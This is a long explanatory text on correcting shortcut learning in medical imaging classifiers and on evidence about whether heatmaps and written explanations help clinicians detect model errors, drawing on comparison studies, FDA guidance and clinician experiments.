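Editing becomes dangerous when two factors usually occur together. Suppose the records also show who uses an inhaler, and most asthmatics do. Training may divide the misleading effect between the two factors, giving asthma −0.35 and the inhaler −0.40. The doctor sets asthma's contribution to +0.81, expecting a risk of 20%. For an asthmatic with an inhaler, the two contributions add up to only +0.41, so the model gives a risk of about 14%. Setting the inhaler's contribution to 0 would fix this but would also change the prediction for patients who use inhalers for other lung diseases.

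The shares can also have opposite signs. If training gives asthma −1.50 and the inhaler +0.75, the total for an asthmatic with an inhaler is still −0.75. If a doctor sees the large negative value and sets it to 0, the +0.75 remains and the predicted risk rises from 5% to 19%. Neither curve shows the effect of its factor alone, so the doctor should look at the combined contribution for typical patients before changing either curve.

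Deleting asthma from the records and retraining the model would be worse, because most of the misleading effect would shift to inhaler use, and the doctor would no longer have an asthma curve in which to spot the problem.

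## Checking the correction and keeping clinicians in the loop

The usual test score is a poor guide to whether a correction worked, because a model can score well by using the shortcut. Suppose developers correct the hypothetical drain detector and run the original and corrected versions on the same 1,000 films (the new results are also invented).

| Group | Films | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
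| Collapsed lung, drain | 160 | 160 | 136 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| No collapse, drain | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| No collapse, no drain | 760 | 760 | 684 |
| All films | 1,000 | 920 | 880 |

Overall accuracy falls from 92% to 88%, so anyone who looked only at that number would keep the faulty model. Accuracy on the combination of diagnosis and artefact that the model handles worst (worst-group accuracy) rises from 0% to 70%. The plain average across all four combinations (average group accuracy) rises from 50% to 81%.

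Developers should also repeat the insertion test. Pasting a drain into a film should now change the model's score no more than pasting in a plain strip does. This test is not enough by itself, because a model that gave every film the same score would pass it.

Accuracy on cases that never had the artefact shows whether the correction damaged anything else. Projective ClArC, for example, halved one network's accuracy on clean skin images.

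The last step is to test both versions on the same films from another hospital. Sharing the films keeps differences in patients and equipment out of the comparison, but if there are few films, the result may still be due to chance. As before, the films must include untreated collapsed lungs.

### Why a better heatmap proves little

A heatmap that moves from the drain to the lung after a correction is weak evidence of success if developers trained the model to produce that heatmap. The heatmap can improve while the model keeps using the drain, and Faruqui and Dubey's results do not rule this out.

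A heatmap from a method that wasn't used in training is somewhat better evidence, although two methods that use the same gradients may miss the same thing. An insertion test is better still because it measures the model's answers. But if developers corrected the model by training it on pasted drains, they should test it with different drains, because it may have learned to ignore only the ones they pasted.

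### Five corrections compared

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five corrections under conditions meant to resemble medical practice, with little data and a very strong shortcut. Three use explanations (Projective ClArC, Right Reason ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation), and two do not (Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO). Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a balanced set, needed a few passes through the data. Group DRO, which updated the whole network, often needed several hundred and sometimes more than a thousand.

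The researchers used four image collections in which they could control the shortcut:

- Squares contains artificial images. The network has to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling contains photographs of celebrities. The shortcut is how solid a watermark looks.
- Blond uses the same photographs to test for hair colour. The shortcut is the person's sex.
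- Camelyon17 contains tissue that may show breast cancer. The shortcut is the colouring typical of each of two hospitals.

They made two datasets of 1,000 images from each collection, with 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training). In the symmetric version, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of the images in each class, which left two minority groups, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut feature was split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other, which left one minority group of the same size. The ninth dataset was the collection of rat ovary images, in which follicle size is a natural shortcut.

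The uncorrected network for symmetric Camelyon17 correctly classified 99% of the validation images, which contained the same shortcut, but only 55.3% of a balanced test set. The table gives the average group accuracy (%) on the test images when the researchers supplied the true group labels. CFKD stands for Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | Right Reason ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting |
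|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
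| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, and Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally do better than the other two. The medical images support this only weakly, since all five corrections average between 76% and 79% over the last three rows, with Group DRO at 78%. Most of the advantage comes from the datasets of squares and celebrities.

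Worst-group accuracy on the medical images gives a different ranking.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | Right Reason ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

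Here Group DRO has the highest average of the five corrections (65%) and CFKD the lowest (50%). On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. These are only three tests, two of them from the same collection, and the researchers chose settings by average group accuracy. The smallest follicle group also had only about a dozen test images. Still, a hospital worried about the patients a model serves worst has no good reason in these results to prefer CFKD to Group DRO.

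The researchers could not find out why CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17. The altered images looked like real tissue, but the researchers lacked the expert knowledge of pathology to tell what a correct alteration should look like.

The set-up also put Deep Feature Reweighting at a disadvantage. The method works best on images the network has not seen, but the researchers had none to spare, so they reused training images. For most datasets the method had only 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. For the follicle dataset it had 372 images, of which the network classified 81.6% correctly, and the method came second.

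CFKD's teacher was again a model trained on balanced data, which a hospital would not have. The comparison is also not an independent check on CFKD, because both researchers had worked on the method with Bender and colleagues, whose earlier paper reports exactly the same scores for symmetric Camelyon17.

### Group labels found by software

Every method in the comparison except CFKD needs group labels, which hospitals rarely have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps. They got usable labels for five of the nine datasets, but the labels were consistently accurate only for the squares data.

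In symmetric Camelyon17, the method grouped images by whether they had a black bar, which covered part of some images from one hospital. All the images with a bar happened to show healthy tissue, so the bar became a clue to the diagnosis and hid the colour difference that the researchers were looking for. In the Blond photographs, the clusters often followed the colour of the background.

Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups. The researchers had to plot the images as points and draw the boundaries between groups by hand, and they already knew which shortcut they were looking for. An auditor who doesn't know the shortcut in advance would probably do worse.

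The table shows average group accuracy with the true labels, followed by the result with the labels from clustering.

| Dataset | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
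| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

Most scores fell, and on the follicles Right Reason ClArC dropped below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. A few scores rose even though the labels had become less accurate. The researchers attribute the increases to having too few validation images to choose reliably between versions of a model.

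### Choosing a model with two validation cases

Most corrections have settings, such as the layer to correct or the strength of a penalty. Developers try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on the validation images. If a minority group has two validation images, the model's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With four groups, whether the model classifies one of those two images correctly changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

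A corrected model that is right on only half of all minority cases will get both validation images right a quarter of the time. If developers try 20 settings that are all this poor, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7%. A much better model, right on 80% of minority cases, will get at least one of the two images wrong 36% of the time, so the developers could easily discard it and keep a worse model that got both right by chance.

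Delzer and Bender found examples of this. On the follicles, the version of Projective ClArC with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test images, while a version that differed only in how they computed the concept direction reached 81.1%. On the Smiling photographs with labels from clustering, one of the 20 versions of Right Reason ClArC with the best validation scores did about as well on the test images as the best version with true labels, but it ranked twelfth on validation, so it was not selected. On the follicles with labels from clustering, validation scores for Right Reason ClArC were almost no help in predicting test scores.

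Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting were less affected because they had few settings to try, so there were fewer chances for a model to score well by luck. Developers using the other methods can get some of this benefit by trying fewer combinations of settings.

The more direct remedy is to collect more minority cases. Measuring an accuracy near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 cases. If the group makes up 1% of patients, a hospital would have to label about 9,600 cases to find that many.

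### Explanatory interactive learning

Developers can also correct a model in repeated rounds, with clinicians taking part in each one. This is called explanatory interactive learning. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, trace it to work by Teso and Kersting in 2019, among others. They also cite a 2020 study in which Schramowski and colleagues had domain experts correct models that relied on misleading features in scientific data. The loop has four steps:

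1. Software selects some images, and the model gives a prediction and an explanation for each.
2. A clinician accepts each explanation or corrects it, for example by marking a drain as irrelevant.
3. Developers update the model with these corrections, for instance by penalising its use of the marked pixels.
4. The updated model explains new images, and the cycle repeats.

The software usually selects the images the model is least certain about. This can hide a shortcut, because a model that relies on drains may be very certain about films with drains, so the radiologist would see few of them. Including some randomly chosen images, or letting the radiologist search the collection, reduces this risk.

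Keeping clinicians in the loop can take a lot of their time. Bender and colleagues consider human feedback impractical for thousands of images. In the 2026 comparison, CFKD generated four altered versions of every training and validation image, or about 4,000 pairs for a dataset of 1,000 images. Judging those pairs would take 100 hours per round at the pace of the dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit, and 11 hours at ten seconds a pair. Correcting heatmaps may need fewer images, since Ross and colleagues changed a network's rule by marking 50. However, those were tiny artificial images.

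Developers therefore need a rule for when to stop. Validation accuracy is unsuitable if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues propose feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactual images, generated from validation cases, in which the teacher agrees that the medically relevant feature has changed:

feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactual images / all counterfactual images

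Suppose a radiologist accepts 90 of 200 images after the first round, 164 after the second and 166 after the third. Feedback accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.82 and then 0.83, so a fourth round is probably not worth her time. Delzer and Bender ran only one round because they expected little benefit from more rounds.

Feedback accuracy measures agreement with the teacher, so it cannot reveal the teacher's mistakes. If the radiologist acting as teacher wrongly accepts a change in brightness as a sign of disease, the model can keep that shortcut and still score well. Before ending the loop, developers should also check worst-group accuracy and how the model responds to an inserted artefact. They should reserve one set of cases for the end, because a test set they consult after every round becomes another validation set.

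### Whether the order of examples affects feedback

The loop depends on people correcting explanations accurately, but early examples may influence how they treat later ones. Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw an AI system succeed early relied on it too much, although they had no way to correct it.

Pesenti and colleagues tested the effect in a task closer to human-in-the-loop correction. They showed participants blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the region an AI model had used to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. There was no real model, so the researchers could control when the errors appeared.

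In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 photographs, with the box in the right place on 60% of them. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. It fell from 80% to 40% for a second group and stayed at 60% for a third. The order made almost no difference to the quality of the feedback. On average, participants' boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face in every group.

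The order of the errors had one small effect. When the model's box was wrong and the face was hard to find, participants who had seen most of the errors early ended up with boxes that overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Early errors apparently made people slightly less willing to follow the model.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the model in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the participant. The second session was the same for everyone, and participants' boxes in it covered 78% of the face, whatever they had seen in the first.

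The difficulty of the photographs mattered far more than their order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in hard ones. Clinicians' corrections may likewise be least accurate on the hardest cases, where a second reviewer would help most. But the participants were not clinicians, and most people can recognise a face, whereas a radiologist may be unsure whether a faint shadow is evidence of disease. The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* describes a study of physicians in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions also did not affect whether they accepted later ones. Shuffling the images is easy, so developers may as well do it.

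### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

A more serious problem is that clinicians may fail to notice a model's mistakes even when they see what happens to the patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

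| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive and rated the drug as more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also rated a useless drug as moderately effective.

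The physicians' own choices made the error harder to notice. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 patients labelled highly sensitive and would have seen about 16 recover, but treated only 11 of the others and would have seen about 8 recover. The recovery rate was the same, but twice as many recoveries followed treatment in the first group. Physicians who gave more doses also tended to rate the drug higher. This correlation fits the idea that they were counting recoveries instead of comparing treated patients with untreated ones, but doesn't prove it.

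No group received the same labels from a person, so the results do not show that physicians trust AI more than other sources. The physicians' opinions of AI, which the researchers measured only in the first experiment, did not predict how much they followed the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the system may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. That justification is weaker for the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

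The task was much simpler than hospital work, and nobody asked the physicians to correct the model. Even so, developers should not assume that clinicians will report a faulty model when patients do badly. A hospital can have staff record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. It can also calculate outcome rates for treated and untreated patients instead of relying on clinicians' impressions.

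### Updating a device that is already in use

In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects a medical device already on the market may need the regulator's permission before patients receive the new version. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can have planned changes reviewed in advance.

The FDA recommends that a plan include:

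- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, validating and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact

The agency reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. The guidance applies to all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo classification for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

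Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still require a new application. Its recommendations are not binding in themselves, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

A plan for the collapsed-lung model could allow the manufacturer to retrain it on more films of untreated patients. The manufacturer might commit to releasing an update only if the model detects at least 75% of untreated collapses, pasting a drain into films raises the average predicted probability of collapse by at most 0.02 more than pasting in a plain strip does, and accuracy on films without drains falls by no more than one percentage point (these limits are invented). Setting the limits before retraining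 makes it harder to justify releasing a model that did well by chance.

Shortcuts that nobody has discovered yet are harder to plan for. If the plan covers only retraining on untreated patients, and a hospital finds after release that the model relies on a new scanner's brightness, the manufacturer may have to submit a new application before releasing the correction.

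## Using explanations to catch errors in single patients

A doctor at the bedside has one prediction and one heatmap. How far a sensible heatmap should raise her trust in the prediction depends on how much more often right predictions have one than wrong predictions do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of being right, given a sensible heatmap = odds before × (share of right predictions with a sensible heatmap / share of wrong predictions with one)

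Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. If 80% of its right predictions and 70% of its wrong ones have sensible heatmaps (invented figures), seeing a sensible heatmap raises the odds that a prediction is right to 1.5 × 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.7, or 63%, so the doctor learns almost nothing from it. If only 20% of the wrong predictions had sensible heatmaps, the odds would rise to 6, or 86%.

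### Heatmaps as error detectors at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues measured how real heatmaps compare. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection and tested both on 25,554 other X-rays: 21,834 from NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as fluid around the lungs, counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

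Each model called a film positive when its score passed a threshold set on NIH films. Between 47% and 66% of these positive calls were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so a warning about individual errors would have been useful. The mix of errors also changed from site to site. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1%, although it still tended to score films with oedema higher than films without it.

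To score plausibility, the researchers used enrichment, which measures how strongly a heatmap concentrates on a region after allowing for the region's size. Their region was the whole chest. They set out three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. For the same finding, heatmaps concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Wrong positive calls have less concentrated heatmaps than right ones.
3. Adding the heatmap's concentration to the model's confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

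The heatmaps were not very accurate. Radiologists had outlined 520 findings in the Stanford films, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outlined region 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point of each finding, hit the region 88.8% of the time.

The first hypothesis held for the convolutional network, whose heatmaps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated in some cases and less in others. A hospital could use such shifts as a sign that its films differ from the training films, but the shifts do not show whether the model has become less reliable.

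For the second hypothesis, the researchers calculated an AUROC for error detection, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. They defined confidence as the distance between the model's score and its threshold.

| Model and signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, heatmap | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
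| Convolutional network, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Transformer, heatmap | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

Confidence was modestly useful everywhere. The heatmap was nearly useless except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where it was still less useful than confidence.

The third hypothesis failed. The researchers built an error detector from the model's confidence and how much its score changed when they mirrored the film, and tuned it on NIH patients. Adding the heatmap changed the detector's AUROC on positive calls by between −0.023 and +0.005, and the margins of error exclude a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

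The loss of 0.023 occurred in Hanoi, the one place where the convolutional network's heatmaps were clearly informative. At NIH, among calls of similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration instead suggested that the call was correct. LIME and SHAP showed the same reversal, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM. Retuning the detector with Hanoi's own labels corrected the direction but still brought no reliable gain.

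Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. Calls of an enlarged heart, for example, had unusually concentrated heatmaps. If most of these calls are wrong at one hospital and right at another, concentration will appear to predict errors at the first and correct answers at the second, even if it cannot separate right from wrong among the enlarged-heart calls. When each finding was considered separately, the convolutional network's heatmaps distinguished right from wrong calls better than chance in only 3 of 20 comparisons, and the transformer's in none of 23.

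### What 1,000 positive calls look like

The Hanoi result for the convolutional network is the most favourable to heatmaps. To express it as counts, suppose the hospital can act on only half of 1,000 positive calls and must choose which.

| Calls kept | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 566 | 434 |
| 500 at random | 283 | 217 |
| 500 with the most plausible heatmaps | 252 | 248 |
| 500 most confident | 210 | 290 |

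Compared with choosing at random, choosing by heatmap avoids about 31 wrong calls and choosing by confidence avoids about 73. The hospital already gets the confidence figure with every prediction.

At NIH, choosing by heatmap was slightly worse than chance, with 324 wrong calls in 500 instead of 318. A doctor who sees one of the more plausible heatmaps should therefore raise her estimate that the call is right from 43% to 50% in Hanoi, but lower it from 36% to 35% at NIH. Without labelled cases from her own hospital, she can't know whether to raise or lower her estimate.

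### Why a confident false alarm can have a plausible heatmap

A network makes a confident positive call when it detects strong evidence for the disease, and a Grad-CAM map shows only where that evidence is. In a false alarm, the evidence is usually something that resembles the disease. For example, a blood vessel seen end-on can look like a small nodule. Because the vessel is in the lung, where a nodule would also be, the heatmap highlights a plausible location even though the network has mistaken the vessel for a nodule.

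The measurements fit this account. At all three sites, the convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong calls. Fewer than 3% of its positive calls had a heatmap less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread one, so a doctor would rarely have seen an absurd heatmap.

But the measure is crude. A radiologist would object to a heatmap that highlighted the left lung when the model reported a nodule in the right one, but enrichment would not change, because both lungs are in the chest. A radiologist's finer judgement might separate right predictions from wrong ones better, though Chapagai and colleagues did not test human readers. The earlier finding that doctors' plausibility ratings did not differ between right and wrong predictions on two imaging tasks gives some reason to doubt that it would.

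Heatmaps did slightly better at revealing missed disease. When the convolutional network wrongly ruled out a finding, its evidence for that finding tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when it ruled one out correctly. In these near misses, the evidence was real but fell short of the threshold. Confidence already identified most of them, but adding heatmaps to a detector retuned on local labels raised the detector's AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and outside site. To benefit, a hospital would need labelled local cases and a heatmap for every disease the model ruled out.

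### A lung cancer study that found the opposite

Poudel and Veksler (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*. They trained three networks to recognise lung cancer on CT scans and explained the predictions with LIME. They report that in every wrong prediction, most of the highlighted patches lay outside the lungs, on the chest wall or the background, while in right predictions the highlighting was concentrated inside the lungs. If this pattern held generally, a doctor could catch errors by checking whether the highlighting was in the lungs.

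The paper does not report the number of wrong predictions. Its accuracies of 98.61%, 97.91% and 93.75% would fit 2, 3 and 9 errors in a test set of 144 images.

| | Chapagai and colleagues | Poudel and Veksler |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 25,554 X-rays | Probably 144 CT images |
| Sources | Three | One |
| Errors behind the main result | 6,790 wrong positive calls for one model, 7,543 for the other | Probably 14 across three models |
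| Judging the heatmap | Computed concentration on the chest | Description of where the highlighting lay |
| Comparison with confidence | Yes | No |

Fourteen errors are too few to establish a rule, and Poudel and Veksler sorted the predictions into right and wrong before examining the maps, which can influence what a person sees. They also don't report how many right predictions had highlighting outside the lungs, and the value of such highlighting as a warning depends on that number. Suppose a network makes 3 errors in 144 images, all with highlighting outside the lungs, and 14 (an invented figure) of its 141 right predictions also have highlighting there. The doctor would get 17 warnings, 14 of them false.

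Both results could still be true. Poudel and Veksler counted the chest wall as outside, whereas the X-ray study's region extended slightly beyond the lungs and heart and included everything between them. A stricter region might have caught more of the X-ray errors. But the X-ray study tested what a doctor needs to know, which is whether the heatmap adds any information beyond the model's confidence at a new hospital, and it used several hundred times as many errors.

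Poudel and Veksler also found that the networks' predictions were almost perfectly correlated (above 0.99), while their LIME maps were weakly correlated (0.22 to 0.25). They conclude that the networks reached the same answers by different visual reasoning. Unstable explanations could also account for the weak correlation between maps, since LIME disagreed with other tools about a single network in the X-ray study.

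### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Even when a heatmap reveals a fault, the clinician has to recognise it. In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants could do so. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that each clinician read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some cases they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and for others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

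The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 not to, according to The Hospitalist. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73%.

| Model | Change without heatmaps (percentage points) | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.0 |

Healthcare Dive reports that the 2.3-point improvement with the biased model was not statistically significant. Yet the biased model's heatmaps were implausible. Some highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in people over 80 but is not a sign of pneumonia. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, infer that the model was responding to age, and discard its answer. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

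The heatmaps in this study contained information about which calls were wrong, but most clinicians apparently didn't use it. Training clinicians to read heatmaps could help with this problem, but not with the one in the X-ray study, where the heatmaps contained little such information.

### Written explanations and heatmaps compared

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations, which might seem easier to interpret. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 films on which a model had suggested one finding: 20 with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers chose films so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.

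Three radiologists also rated how accurately each explanation described the film. An explanation can be mostly correct even when the suggestion is wrong. On one film, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly. Kayser and colleagues named the four possible combinations of correct or incorrect suggestion and correct or incorrect explanation.

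| | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation more correct | Misleading | Convincing |

Over all the films, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the suggestion was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. In the "misleading" cases, the text made them 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation.

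This is over-reliance, in which people accept the model's answer when they should reject it. The text generator's design may have contributed. The generator received the model's suggested finding and wrote reasons for it in the style of a radiology report, so the reasons were as fluent for wrong suggestions as for right ones.

Text and a heatmap together worked best in the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. In the "misleading" and "confusing" cases, participants did better without a heatmap. A doctor cannot tell in advance which kind of case she has, so developers need explanations that become noticeably worse when the prediction is wrong.

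Asking users which explanation they preferred would have led developers to the riskiest choice. About 78% of participants ranked the model with written explanations first or second, and they judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate, although every condition used the same classifier.

### The public and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how over-reliance depends on medical knowledge. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without help from an AI model that classified 10 of them correctly. Participants saw either the model's answer and confidence alone or the answer with one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

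| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text gave the largest gain and the largest loss. If the researchers had reported only the last column, text would have looked like the best design.

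A short calculation shows what the explanations were doing. If the AI is right with probability a, and people gain g points when it is right and lose l points when it is wrong, the overall change is

a × g − (1 − a) × l

This is zero when a = l/(g + l). The break-even point is 14.6/23.2, or 63%, for the answer alone, 62% for heatmaps, and 61% for similar images and text. If the explanations had helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, the break-even point should have fallen well below 63%. It hardly moved, so the explanations mainly made people follow the AI more. If the AI were right only half the time and people reacted in the same way, they would lose 3.9 points with text and 3.0 with the answer alone.

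In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each of 12 images drawn from a wide range of skin conditions. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points. Text helped least (+17.7 points) and the bare answer helped most (+25.8), but the difference was not significant. Wrong AI answers barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

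That conclusion is doubtful, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has followed the AI completely, but her score stays the same. Xu and colleagues offer better evidence from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Even so, the experiment does not show how physicians would respond to wrong advice about diseases they usually recognise.

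The researchers also had some participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and others answer after. Final accuracy was about the same either way, but seeing the suggestion first tended to increase the share of "deferential" participants, those who were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Among physicians with text explanations, the share rose by 19 points. The label is rough here too, because a physician who is right 11.5% of the time would miss two such images in a row 78% of the time without following the AI. Recording one's own answer first takes little effort and may help, but this experiment only weakly supports it.

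### An explanation that helped dermatologists

The best result for explanations comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 magnified skin images, half of them melanomas, while the researchers recorded their eye movements. In the first phase, the dermatologists saw the AI's diagnosis. In the second, they saw the same images with an explanation that named a feature dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where it was. The classifier had learned these features from dermatologists' annotations.

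Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or less than half an additional correctly classified image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. Among the 25 tested with a dedicated eye-tracking device instead of a webcam, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

Because everyone saw the explanations second, some of the gain may have come from looking at the images twice. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely, citing research in which physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. But a second look can help even physicians who don't remember the first, and only a control group that saw the diagnosis without an explanation both times could rule this out.

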